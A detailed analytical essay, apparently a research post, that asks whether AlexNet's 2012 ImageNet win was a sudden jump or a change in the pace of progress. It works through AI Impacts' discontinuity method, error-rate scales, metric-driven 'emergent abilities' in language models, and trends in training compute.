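Gary Marcus, a psychologist also at New York University, had a different objection. On 23 November, Markoff (2012) reported in the New York Times that deep learning was bringing "startling gains" in vision, speech recognition and drug design. Marcus replied within days in a New Yorker essay, *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* He argued that deep learning was only part of what an intelligent machine would need, and wrote that Hinton had built a better ladder, but a better ladder doesn't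 necessarily get you to the moon. Marcus said that deep learning had no way to represent causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, and no obvious way to draw logical inferences. He thought it would probably struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling". He added that the most powerful systems, such as Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show Jeopardy!, used deep learning and similar techniques as one element among many.

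Later results went against much of this. Large language models, which are also deep networks, use words like "sibling" correctly, relate symptoms to diseases and write mathematical proofs that other software can check. They are now central to the most capable systems, though Marcus can fairly point out that many of those systems also use search and conventional programs. He restated his doubts in *Deep Learning* (2018) and *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), and networks kept improving after both.

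Marcus's arguments don't show that progress in image recognition was gradual. He never denied that the networks were good at it, and in Nautilus he called deep learning "a terrific tool" for recognising syllables and objects. Someone can accept everything in his 2012 essay and still believe that the error in the ImageNet contest fell suddenly.

### Whether an earlier entry would have removed the jump

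The argument from late entry depends on what convolutional networks would have scored in 2010 and 2011, when the best known entries used other methods. Let $e_F(t)$ be the error of the best Fisher-vector program in year $t$, and $e_C(t)$ the error of the best convolutional network that anyone could have built that year. If people had entered both every year, the winning error would have been

$$\min\{e_F(t),\, e_C(t)\}.$$

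Suppose a network could have achieved an error rate of 24% in 2010 and 20% in 2011. The winning errors would then have declined steadily, from 24% to 20% to 16.4%, and the real results would show a sudden drop only because the network entered late. If its error rates would instead have been 45% and 30%, it would have lost both years, and the winning errors would still have been 28.2%, 25.8% and 16.4%. The winning error would have dropped sharply in 2012 even though the method had been improving all along.

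Nobody ran this experiment at the time, so we can only guess which case is closer. The first case is hard to believe for 2010, because Nvidia released the GTX 580 only in November of that year. By 2011 a team could have had the processors, the training photographs and a working GPU program. But it would not have had dropout, which AlexNet needed, and it would also have needed something like the eight months of adjustments that LeCun mentions. Even with AlexNet's design published, some 2013 networks did no better than Fisher vectors. A good network in 2011 might have come close to the Fisher vectors or slightly beaten them, but 20% seems optimistic.

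The results on small images could not have settled this in advance. Traffic signs are flat, and people design them to be easy to tell apart. The images in the traffic sign contest were already cropped around the sign, and there were 43 classes instead of 1,000. AlexNet took in 224 × 224 pixels, about 22 times as many as IDSIA's traffic sign networks. CIFAR-10 was closer to ImageNet because it used photographs of animals and vehicles, but the best published network in 2011 still got almost one image in five wrong with only ten categories. It would have been reasonable to conclude that networks were still some way from handling 1,000. Neither LeCun's group nor IDSIA entered the 2012 ImageNet classification contest, although they had the two best networks in the traffic sign final. They may have been busy with other work, but they don't seem to have expected to win easily.

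The one better clue came earlier in 2012, when a team at Google and Stanford trained a somewhat different kind of neural network on ImageNet photographs in about 20,000 categories. Grace reports that it named 15.8% of the photographs correctly, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best, which must have been about 9%. Anyone who followed that work had reason to think that a neural network could beat hand-designed features on large photographs, but much less reason to expect a ten-point lead on the contest's 1,000 categories, especially from a program that ran on two gaming graphics cards.

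The long history of convolutional networks explains where AlexNet came from, but the accuracy of the programs people could use still jumped. Someone who wanted to sort photographs could get a far more accurate program at the end of 2012 than a year earlier. The thirty years of work on digits and signs didn't help that person until somebody trained a large network on photographs. If researchers had tried networks on ImageNet every year, and both networks and Fisher vectors had improved smoothly, the winning error would have fallen at the networks' faster rate from the year they overtook Fisher vectors.

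## The view that the pace changed, not the level

A switch to a faster-improving method can speed up progress without causing a sudden jump, so that each winner beats the last by a wider margin than before. On this view, AlexNet was the first result in a period of faster progress. It stands out because progress just before it was slow, but the advances of 2014 and 2015 were at least as large as AlexNet's.

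This view is an interpretation of the contest's results, and no researcher seems to have argued for it at length. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* comes close. Its writer recalls that accuracy "started going up" in 2012 or 2013 after "years of nothing", but also places the first deep learning entries far above the ceiling that older techniques implied, which is an argument for a jump.

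### Counting halvings of the error

The case for a change of pace depends on measuring progress in halvings. If the winning error goes from $e_{t-1}$ to $e_t$, the number of halvings that year is

$$h_t = \log_2\frac{e_{t-1}}{e_t}.$$

Falls from 20% to 10% and from 4% to 2% each count as one halving. In 2012, AlexNet cut the winning error rate from 25.8% to 16.4%, a ratio of 1.57. That is 2 to the power 0.65, so it counts as 0.65 halvings. The table gives this figure for every winner and adds two other scales. The last column uses the average number of images per mistake, which is one divided by the error rate.

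| Year | Winning error | Fall in percentage points | Halvings | Extra images per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.65 | 2.2 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.49 | 2.4 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.91 | 13.1 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 0.26 | 5.4 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 0.41 | 11.0 |

Measured in halvings of the error rate, the 2014 and 2015 improvements were both larger than AlexNet's. Chance in the choice of test images can't explain this order. Based on the 99.9% confidence intervals that Russakovsky and colleagues give, the 2014 improvement was at least 0.72 halvings. AlexNet's was at most 0.69, if we take the 2011 error as exact.

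If the error had fallen by the same proportion every year from 2011 to 2015, it would have been 15.7% in 2012, 9.6% in 2013 and 5.9% in 2014. All three actual results, including AlexNet's, were slightly worse. If AlexNet had been a one-off and progress had then gone back to 0.13 halvings a year, the 2015 winner would have had an error of about 12.6%, three and a half times the real one.

### Why percentage points give a different answer

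In percentage points, 2012 is by far the largest step, nearly twice the size of the next. The two scales give different results because the same proportional improvement removes fewer points when there is less error left. AlexNet's 0.65 halvings cut the error by 9.4 points, from 25.8% to 16.4%. The same 0.65 halvings would have cut only 2.4 points from the 6.7% of 2014. Later systems could not have kept matching AlexNet's drop in points, because one more drop of 9.4 would have left an error of 7.0%, and a second would have taken it below zero.

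For this reason, AI Impacts considers it implausible that the error rate would fall by the same number of percentage points each year. Its researchers expect that cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. They prefer to use the logarithm or the reciprocal of the error rate, and the last column shows the reciprocal. On that scale, AlexNet's improvement is smaller than every later winner's.

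Percentage points are still useful because they show how many fewer mistakes a user would see. Per thousand photographs, AlexNet made 94 fewer mistakes than the 2011 winner, and the 2015 winner made 31 fewer than the 2014 winner. If every mistake matters equally, 2012 brought the larger improvement. Halvings measure the pace of research better if a typical improvement removes a fixed share of the remaining mistakes. That assumption is reasonable, but the contest results can't prove it.

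Until 2015, though, the pace quickened on all three scales. In points, the error fell by 2.4 in 2011 and by an average of 4.3 a year from 2013 to 2015. In halvings, the rate rose from 0.13 to 0.73 a year. Whether 2012 also contained a jump depends on the scale. One way to check is to assume that the later pace already applied between 2011 and 2012, and subtract it from AlexNet's improvement. In halvings, the improvement was 0.65, less than the later pace of 0.73, so no jump remains. In points, 9.4 minus 4.3 leaves a jump of 5.1 on top of the faster pace.

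### What could have made the error fall faster

Growth in the number of teams is an obvious possible explanation for the faster progress, but it doesn't fit the yearly results well. The first three contests had 11, 4 and 6 teams, and the next two, in 2013 and 2014, had 24 and 36. A larger field tends to have a better winner even if the average team is no better, but each added team helps less than the last. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 6 is on average 1.3 standard deviations better than the mean, the best of 24 about 1.9 and the best of 36 about 2.1. The growth in teams should therefore have helped much more in 2013 than in 2014, yet the winning result improved less in 2013. In 2016 the contest drew 172 entries, but that year's improvement was the smallest since 2011.

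Results from the runners-up also suggest that progress after 2012 was broad and didn't depend on a lucky winner. Without Clarifai, the winning error in 2013 would have been 13.0%, and without GoogLeNet, it would have been 7.3% in 2014. The drop between those two results is 0.82 halvings, about the same as between the actual winners. The 2012 advance, however, came from one team. Without SuperVision, the winning error that year would have been 26.2%, slightly worse than in 2011. People who believe in a jump can cite this as evidence, but those who think only the pace changed can reply that no other team had yet tried the faster-improving method at that scale.

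Having more teams may have mattered mainly because they could borrow more ideas from each other. It also meant more results were published along the way. A commenter on *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* argues that the curve of progress has more data points because researchers want to hold benchmark records. If several groups each publish part of an improvement, the total is unlikely to surprise anyone, even when it is as large as AlexNet's.

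Networks also got deeper, from AlexNet's eight layers to 152 in 2015, though the deeper ones needed design changes to be worth building. Google's 2014 winner, for example, added layers that compress the data inside the network, which let the team make it deeper and wider without much extra computation.

A third cause is that a new method usually has obvious faults that nobody has had time to fix. Matthew Zeiler's company Clarifai, which won in 2013, chose its network designs with the help of a technique for visualising what the parts of a network respond to. It then averaged several large networks, as the Toronto team had done. Fisher vectors had already been through years of this sort of refinement.

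How long a fast pace lasts depends on which of these causes produced it. Networks can keep growing as long as somebody pays for the computers, but easy repairs run out. The drop from 0.91 halvings in 2015 to 0.26 in 2016 is consistent with easy gains running out, but two or three other explanations fit it as well.

### Changes of pace in other technologies

AI Impacts has looked for jumps in the history of many technologies, and in some its researchers also noticed a lasting change in the rate of progress. Its *Historic trends in book production* covers Western Europe from the year 600 to 1800. Its *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* tracks the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance. The airspeed figures come from its *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, and the figures for cars and other land vehicles come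 from its *Historic trends in land speed records*.

| Measure | Advance | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced per century | Printing press, about 1439 | Doubled every 104 years | Doubled every 43 years |
| Highest superconducting temperature | A new ceramic, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 jet, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
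| Land speed record | Jet-propelled vehicles, 1964 | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |

Progress in superconductors closely parallels the contest. Physicists had slowly raised the record temperature for superconductivity from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to less than 30, and the accepted theory seemed to put a limit near there. In 1986 a ceramic from an unexpected family of materials reached 35 kelvin. A related material reached 93 the next year, and the record passed 130 within a few years. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calls this a case where a new technology "doesn't necessarily cause a jump so much as a new rate of progress". She says something similar about the Egyptian pyramids, but not about AlexNet, which her post lists among the cases where AI Impacts found no clear jump.

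The faster growth in book production after printing probably had new causes. In the Middle Ages, the numbers of universities and monasteries and the growth of towns explain nearly 60% of the variation in book output per person. Once printing arrived, falling prices made learning to read more worthwhile, and the larger market then lowered prices further. Something similar may have happened after 2012, when AlexNet's success attracted teams whose improvements attracted more teams. But the figures for handwritten books depend on many corrections, so the true change in growth may have been larger or smaller.

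The parallels give less support to the claim that the pace changed without a jump. AI Impacts also found a jump of 140 years' worth of progress in superconducting temperature in 1987, one of 19 years in airspeed in 1956, and large ones in book production, though the data points for books are 50 or 100 years apart. Land speed is the best example of a new method that brought no immediate jump. The first jet-propelled vehicle was not ahead of the earlier trend, and the rapid gains came only with its successors. But when AI Impacts divided the history into several trends, it found jumps of 12 and 13 years in the third and fourth jet-propelled records.

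Some of the faster rates were also brief. The land speed rate of 164 mph a year lasted only through 1964 and 1965, and the airspeed figure covers only the years up to 1965. For superconductors that work without high pressure, Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that a record of minus 220 degrees Fahrenheit (about 133 kelvin) stood for more than 30 years.

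These cases also can't be used to estimate how often a new method speeds up progress, because AI Impacts deliberately chose technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The researchers also had to judge whether a trend that starts flat and then steepens is one curve or two straight lines, and it shows a change of pace only if it is treated as two lines.

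### How slow progress was before 2012

The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of the earlier pace of progress. That estimate rests on a single change, from 28.2% error in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous".

The 2011 contest was also a poor sample. Only four teams took part in the classification task, and NEC, which had won in 2010, was not among them. Xerox, the winner, had an error rate of 33.6% the year before, so it improved by 0.38 halvings. Tokyo improved by 0.31. If NEC had returned and improved as much as Xerox, its error rate would have been about 21.7%. The yearly improvements would then have been 0.38 halvings in 2011, 0.40 in 2012, 0.49 in 2013 and 0.80 in 2014. Progress would still have sped up, but most clearly in 2014 rather than with AlexNet in 2012.

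That scenario probably overestimates the older methods. Xerox started well behind NEC, and catching up is easier than leading. On the 2010 photographs, the best published program with Fisher vectors only got its error rate down to 25.7%. If an error rate close to 21.7% had been achievable in 2011, it is odd that three strong teams were still between 26% and 27% a year later. The old pace was probably slow, but one step is too little evidence for a ratio as precise as "five or six times faster".

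Results from the contest's localisation task, where programs also had to mark the object's position, don't support this view. The best error fell from 42.5% in 2011 to 34.2%, 29.9% and 25.3% in the next three years, or by 0.31, 0.19 and 0.24 halvings. The 2012 drop was the largest even on this scale, which gives later progress more weight. The task began only in 2011, so there is no earlier pace to compare with, and fewer teams worked on it seriously. Still, the faster progress of 2014 in naming objects did not carry over to locating them.

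### The slowdown after 2015

If progress sped up in 2012, it soon slowed again. From 2015 to 2017 the error fell by an average of 0.33 halvings a year, less than half the rate of the previous three years.

The test itself may explain part of this. By 2014 there was little left to gain on many categories. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best accuracy any entry from 2012 to 2014 achieved on each category, and found that it was 100% for 121 of the 1,000. The hardest categories, with accuracy as low as 59%, included hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants. Wrong labels could also set a minimum error rate for any program that doesn't cheat. The winners from 2015 on made fewer errors than the better human annotator, so human performance is not the limit.

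An error floor can hide progress, because programs can only reduce the error above it. If the floor is $f$, the fair measure of a year's progress is $\log_2\frac{e_{t-1}-f}{e_t-f}$. The organisers checked 1,500 images and found five wrong labels, about 0.3%. Using that as the floor changes the steps for 2015, 2016 and 2017 only slightly, to 0.98, 0.28 and 0.47. With a floor of 1%, they become 1.15, 0.37 and 0.67. The floor is probably not much higher than 1%, because a later program called Florence exceeded 99% top-5 accuracy.

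No fixed floor could remove the slowdown completely. For the 2016 step to match the 2015 step, $f$ would have to be about 2.9%, but the 2017 winner's error was lower than that. Progress therefore slowed after 2015, though the later rate of 0.33 halvings a year was still more than twice the 0.13 of 2011. In percentage points, the last two contests each brought less improvement than the one before AlexNet.

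## How large the 2012 step was, measured in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts measures an advance by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came, so that AlexNet's 9.4-percentage-point fall in error can be compared with a faster ship or a stronger explosive. It puts AlexNet three to six years ahead, too few to count as a jump under its rules. But that estimate depends on only two earlier results, and other reasonable choices of baseline and scale give estimates from under three years to almost fifteen.

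### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019. The researchers first choose a metric. One invention can affect many metrics, and for the cotton gin they list cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it and the number of injuries, among others. They then collect the best value known at each date and decide what shape the earlier trend had, usually a straight line or exponential growth. They also judge when the current trend began, so if a record hardly moved from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they may measure the rate from 1967.

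The rate is the average between the first and last points of that trend. If the metric stood at $m_0$ in year $t_0$ and at $m_1$ in year $t_1$, the rate is

$$r = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{t_1 - t_0},$$

and a new result $m_a$ in year $t_a$ represents a jump of

$$D = \frac{m_a - m_1}{r} - (t_a - t_1).$$

The fraction is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the new progress. The subtraction removes the years that passed. Suppose a metric had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of earlier progress. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once, the jump is zero.

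AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of earlier progress and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. A researcher also judges whether the jump is "robust", meaning that it clearly departs from an established trend. A short or noisy trend could continue in many ways, so a result that differs from the best guess is less surprising. For example, argon flashes raised the maximum brightness of artificial light in 1943 by about 1,000 years' worth of progress, but Grace judged that jump not robust.

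The number of years a jump represents can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The nineteenth-century steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts estimates that it was around 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth followed a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards infinity at a definite date.

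### The AlexNet result

For the ImageNet contest, the earlier trend consists of the winning error rates in 2010 and 2011, 28.2% and 25.8%. AlexNet's error in 2012 was 16.4%. Since progress here means a falling number, the calculation on raw error is

$$D = \frac{25.8 - 16.4}{28.2 - 25.8} - 1 = \frac{9.4}{2.4} - 1 = 2.9 \text{ years}.$$

The table repeats it on the two other scales that AI Impacts used.

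| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain in 2011 | Gain in 2012 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of 1 / error | 1.826 | 1.955 | 2.608 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 |
| 1 / error | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.330 | 2.222 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts rounds these to 3, 4 and 6 years, all below its ten-year threshold.

It prefers the lower two rows because the calculation assumes that the earlier trend was a straight line, and raw error cannot keep falling in a straight line for long. At 2.4 points a year, it would reach zero late in 2021. On the logarithmic scale, the earlier trend is equivalent to the error shrinking by 8.5% every year. On the reciprocal scale, it is equivalent to the number of images per mistake growing by about one every three years.

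Extending the old trend to 2012 gives nearly the same error on all three scales (23.4%, 23.6% and 23.8%). But the trend would have reached 16.4% in late 2014 on raw error, in early 2016 on the logarithm and in the second half of 2017 on the reciprocal.

AI Impacts included AlexNet's six-year jump in a list of "notable discontinuities under 10 years". Grace writes that AlexNet made important progress but was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, which she notes was very short.

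### How much depends on the 2011 result

AI Impacts doesn't measure a jump unless the metric has at least two earlier data points. ImageNet had exactly two before AlexNet, so if AlexNet had entered a year earlier, AI Impacts would have had no trend to compare it with.

With so little data, a small change in the 2011 result changes the estimate a lot. If that year's winner had been 1.2 points worse, at 27.0%, AlexNet would have been 7.8 years ahead measured by raw error, 10.5 by its logarithm and 14.2 by its reciprocal. If the winner had been 1.2 points better, at 24.6%, the figures would have been 1.3, 2.0 and 2.9 years. A difference of that size is not unusual, since Xerox's error rose by 1.3 points between 2011 and 2012.

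The estimate depends even more on which teams took part in 2011. Without Xerox, the best error that year would have been Amsterdam's 31.0%. The record would have stayed at 28.2%, so the formula would have required dividing by zero. If NEC had returned and matched Xerox's rate of improvement, reaching 21.7%, AlexNet would have been within half a year of the trend on all three scales.

The estimate of three to six years therefore has a very wide margin of error. The size of AlexNet's improvement is well established, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the earlier rate of progress.

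### If the 2012 stall counts

Since no program with hand-designed features beat the 2011 record in 2012, one can argue that the older methods took two years to get from 28.2% to 25.8%, a rate of 1.2 points a year. If AlexNet is also compared with what other teams could do in the same year, no time has passed between the two results and there is nothing to subtract. The calculation on raw error becomes

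$$D = \frac{9.4}{1.2} = 7.8 \text{ years},$$

and the other two scales give 10.2 and 13.5 years. AI Impacts did not make this calculation, which simply puts different numbers into its formula. Most of the increase comes from the slower rate. With the slower rate but a year still subtracted, the figures are 6.8, 9.2 and 12.5.

AI Impacts' version fits its rules, which compare each new record with the previous one and subtract the years between them. A forecaster in the summer of 2012 also could not have known about the stall, because the organisers announced all of that year's results together. But the larger figures are a better measure of how much the Toronto network added to what the field could do in 2012, because they come from comparing it with the other methods of that year. On the two scales AI Impacts prefers, the larger figures pass the ten-year threshold, though the trend is so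 short that the jump would probably not qualify as robust.

### The same photographs in every year

According to Russakovsky and colleagues, only 639 categories stayed in all five contests from 2010 to 2014. The changes in categories could have distorted both the trend and the jump. Comparing programs on the 2010 test images avoids this problem. The error rate on those images was 28.2% for that year's winner, 25.7% for a Fisher-vector program published in 2011, and 17.0% for AlexNet.

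*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also gives top-1 errors for the three programs: 47.1%, 45.7% and 37.5%. The next table applies the same formula to both sets of results. In the rows marked "stall counted", the earlier progress took two years and nothing is subtracted.

| Results used | Error rate | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest results, top-5 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
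| Contest results, top-5, stall counted | 7.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| 2010 images, top-5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 2010 images, top-5, stall counted | 7.0 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| 2010 images, top-1 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 2010 images, top-1, stall counted | 11.7 | 13.1 | 14.7 |

The change of test images makes little difference to the size of the jump. Keeping the images fixed makes the jump in top-5 error slightly smaller, but this is partly because the 17.0% is for a single network and the 16.4% is for an average of five. A single network had an error of 18.2% on the 2012 images, so that test seems to have been a little harder. If averaging had helped as much on the 2010 images, the error there would have been about 15.3%, and AlexNet would have been 3.2, 4.6 and 6.6 years ahead without counting the stall.

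The choice between top-5 and top-1 error matters more. The Fisher-vector program had improved top-1 error by only 1.4 points, so AlexNet's 8.2-point improvement equals more years of earlier progress by that measure. If the stall is counted, the jump in top-1 error is worth more than ten years on every scale. These results also suggest that the stall was real. The 2011 program's result on the 2010 images was still the best published when the Toronto team wrote its paper in 2012, and new dog breeds could not have held other teams back on those images.

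The team also tested its network on a larger collection of 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories. The top-5 error fell from 60.9%, the best published result, to 40.9%. This drop is twice the contest's step in percentage points but smaller in halvings, at 0.57 compared with 0.65. Neither figure can be converted into years because there is no earlier trend on that collection.

### Why jumps look small in fast-moving fields

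The formula divides by the earlier rate of progress, so an advance has to be larger to count as a jump in a field that was already improving quickly. For example, over about a thousand years before nuclear weapons, explosives went from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and AI Impacts counts this as a jump of about 7,000 years. In a field where performance doubles every year, the same proportional improvement would be worth only about 11 years of progress. If it came a year after the last record, the jump would be ten years, barely reaching the threshold.

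In the ImageNet contest, a ten-year jump was impossible when measured by raw error. The winning error was 25.8% and falling by 2.4 points a year, so even a program that made no mistakes would have been 25.8 / 2.4 − 1 = 9.75 years ahead. To reach ten years, AlexNet would have needed an error of 13.3% on the reciprocal scale or 9.7% on the logarithmic scale. The latter is lower than the 2013 winner's error.

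Measuring an advance in years is still useful to someone who plans around a trend. A regulator or company that expects a capability in 2018 loses six years of preparation if it arrives in 2012, whatever the size of the technical improvement. But the number of years is a poor guide to how unusual an advance was within its own field. Grace points out that progress in chess programs was so smooth that a 2008 result only four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet was about as far ahead on the logarithmic scale, but two earlier results are too few to show how much the contest's results normally varied from year to year. AlexNet's lead of nearly ten percentage points over the other 2012 teams is better evidence that it was unusual.

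### Jumps created by the choice of metric

Metrics can do more than stretch or shrink a jump. In some cases they can create one out of steady progress.

Whether progress is sudden or gradual has also been a central question in research on large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that many of these sudden gains come from the way researchers score the answers.

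A language model produces text in small units called tokens. Suppose the probability $p$ that it gets a token right rises smoothly as models grow. If a task needs $L$ tokens, and an answer scores only when every token is right, the expected score is about

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L,$$

as long as errors in different tokens are independent. With $L = 5$, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts accuracy from 3% to 17%. Raising it by the same amount again, to 0.9, lifts accuracy to 59%. The expected number of wrong tokens, $L(1-p)$, falls by one each time, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. A small test makes the effect worse, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will probably score zero on 100 questions.

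Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, with multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. The larger models seemed to acquire these skills suddenly when only a perfect answer counted, but improvement was smooth when the researchers counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the strict measure. The researchers also found that two strict metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

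The researchers then produced sudden gains in vision, which nobody had reported before as far as they knew. In one experiment, small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs from CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. In another experiment, networks learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with network size, but the share of short sequences with every character right rose abruptly. The researchers produced a similar effect with LeNet networks on the MNIST digits. Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, says there were no earlier reports because vision researchers don't normally use such harsh metrics.

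The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) concludes that smoother metrics remove some of the jumps in language models' scores, but not all. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting weights split into a group that has acquired the skill and a group that hasn't, and averaging over many runs can make the change look gradual. The survey also draws on work by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who would call an ability emergent only with evidence that the network's internal workings have reorganised. By that standard, a sudden rise in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

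Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out real jumps. They wrote that language models may well have emergent abilities and that the best metric may depend on what people want. Someone adding up invoices, for example, needs the exact total, so the strict metric is the right one for them.

Their argument compares models of different sizes, whereas the dispute over AlexNet compares different years. The arithmetic applies to both, but it doesn't explain the 2012 result well. The contest scored each photograph separately, much as their experiment scored single characters when it found that accuracy rose smoothly. It used 100,000 test images, and the earlier winners already got more than 70% of them right, so earlier progress was not missed because the test was too small to detect gains near zero.

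The cut-off in top-5 error is unlikely to explain the 2012 jump, because top-1 error has a different cut-off and shows an even larger jump in years. The top-5 cut-off could make steady progress look sudden if an unusual number of correct labels happened to reach fifth place in 2012, because a program gets no credit for moving a label from fiftieth place to sixth but does for moving it from sixth to fifth.

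A stricter metric could have made AlexNet's improvement look much larger. If a program had to classify 20 photographs in a row correctly, and its mistakes were independent, the 2010 winner would have succeeded 0.13% of the time, the 2011 winner 0.26% and AlexNet 2.8%. By AI Impacts' method, AlexNet's improvement would then equal more than 19 years of earlier progress, compared with 2.9 years when the same three programs are measured by raw error.

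## How much of the gain came from computing power and data

The estimates in years extrapolate only from earlier error rates. Before 2012, a forecaster could also have tracked the programs' inputs, mainly the number of labelled photographs and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. If error falls predictably as these inputs grow, and they had grown smoothly, the forecaster could have predicted AlexNet's result from them, even though it was not predictable from earlier winning scores. If the result came from a new idea, tracking the inputs would not have helped. If the inputs themselves jumped, that would explain the result but make it no easier to foresee.

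### AlexNet's inputs

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put AlexNet's training compute at about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and its training set at 1.28 million images. They describe a simple way to count operations:

$$\text{training compute} = 3 \times \text{operations per image} \times \text{passes} \times \text{images}.$$

AlexNet needed about 1.4 billion operations to run one photograph through the network once. Training on that photograph took about three times as many, because backpropagation takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Over 90 passes through 1.28 million images, the total was about 4.8 × 10^17 operations.

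The big increase in training data came in 2010, when the first ImageNet contest offered more than sixty times as many images as PASCAL VOC. The number stayed about the same through 2012, when Tokyo, Oxford and Xerox had the same images as the Toronto team. The increase may have been necessary for AlexNet, which overfitted badly without dropout even on 1.2 million images, but it can't explain why the error fell two years later.

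Training compute is harder to judge. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated it for 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that it doubled about every 21 months up to 2010 and about every six months afterwards, with "no noticeable discontinuities" in between. Among systems that set a new record for compute, they did find a break in September 2015, around the time of the Go program AlphaGo. Their collection has since grown into *AI models*, a public database run by the research institute Epoch AI.

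Whether AlexNet's compute was a leap depends on which of their trend lines one uses. The table extends three of them to September 2012. The figures are rough because the published endpoints are rounded and each system's compute is uncertain by a factor of about two.

| Systems used for the trend | Doubling time | Expected compute | AlexNet compared with trend | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
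| 1952 to 2009 | 21.3 months | 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 800 times | 17 |
| 1952 to 2011 | 19.6 months | 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 110 times | 11 |
| September 2012 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 6 times | 1.2 |

The last row relies on hindsight from 2022, when AlexNet could be seen to have used more compute than a typical milestone system of its date, but not remarkably more. It used perhaps 15 to 35 times as much as was typical for vision systems alone. But in 2011, a forecaster with sixty years of records would have expected the next milestone to use about a hundredth of the compute AlexNet used. The only sign of faster growth before AlexNet comes from seven systems published in 2010 and 2011. Sevilla and colleagues still date the deep learning era from 2010, partly because researchers had already trained a network of 100 million parameters on graphics processors in 2009.

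So compute probably did rise abruptly in the years just before AlexNet, and few people could have seen a trend in it. The totals also leave out trial runs. The Toronto team spent months adjusting its network, but the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP covers only the final training.

### A formula for effective compute and effective data

To separate the effects of compute, data and better methods, Erdil and Besiroglu collected 124 computer vision models tested on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They took at most three from any paper. They left out later re-implementations, which might benefit from newer software, and networks whose design came from an automated search. They then fitted a formula for top-1 accuracy $P$ (one minus the top-1 error):

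$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,(y-2012) + 0.154\,\ln\frac{F}{F_A},$$

$$D = 1.783 + 0.019\,(y-2012) + 0.063\,\ln\frac{N}{N_A}.$$

Here $y$ is the year, $F$ is the training compute, $N$ is the number of training images, and $F_A$ and $N_A$ are AlexNet's values for $F$ and $N$. $C$ is effective compute and $D$ is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. They are "effective" because the terms with the year count better methods as if they were extra compute or images. The function $\sigma$ turns $C$ and $D$ each into a number between 0 and 1, and the formula multiplies the two numbers, so a low value of either limits accuracy.

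For AlexNet itself the year and input terms vanish, which leaves 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7% accuracy. The real figure was about 63%.

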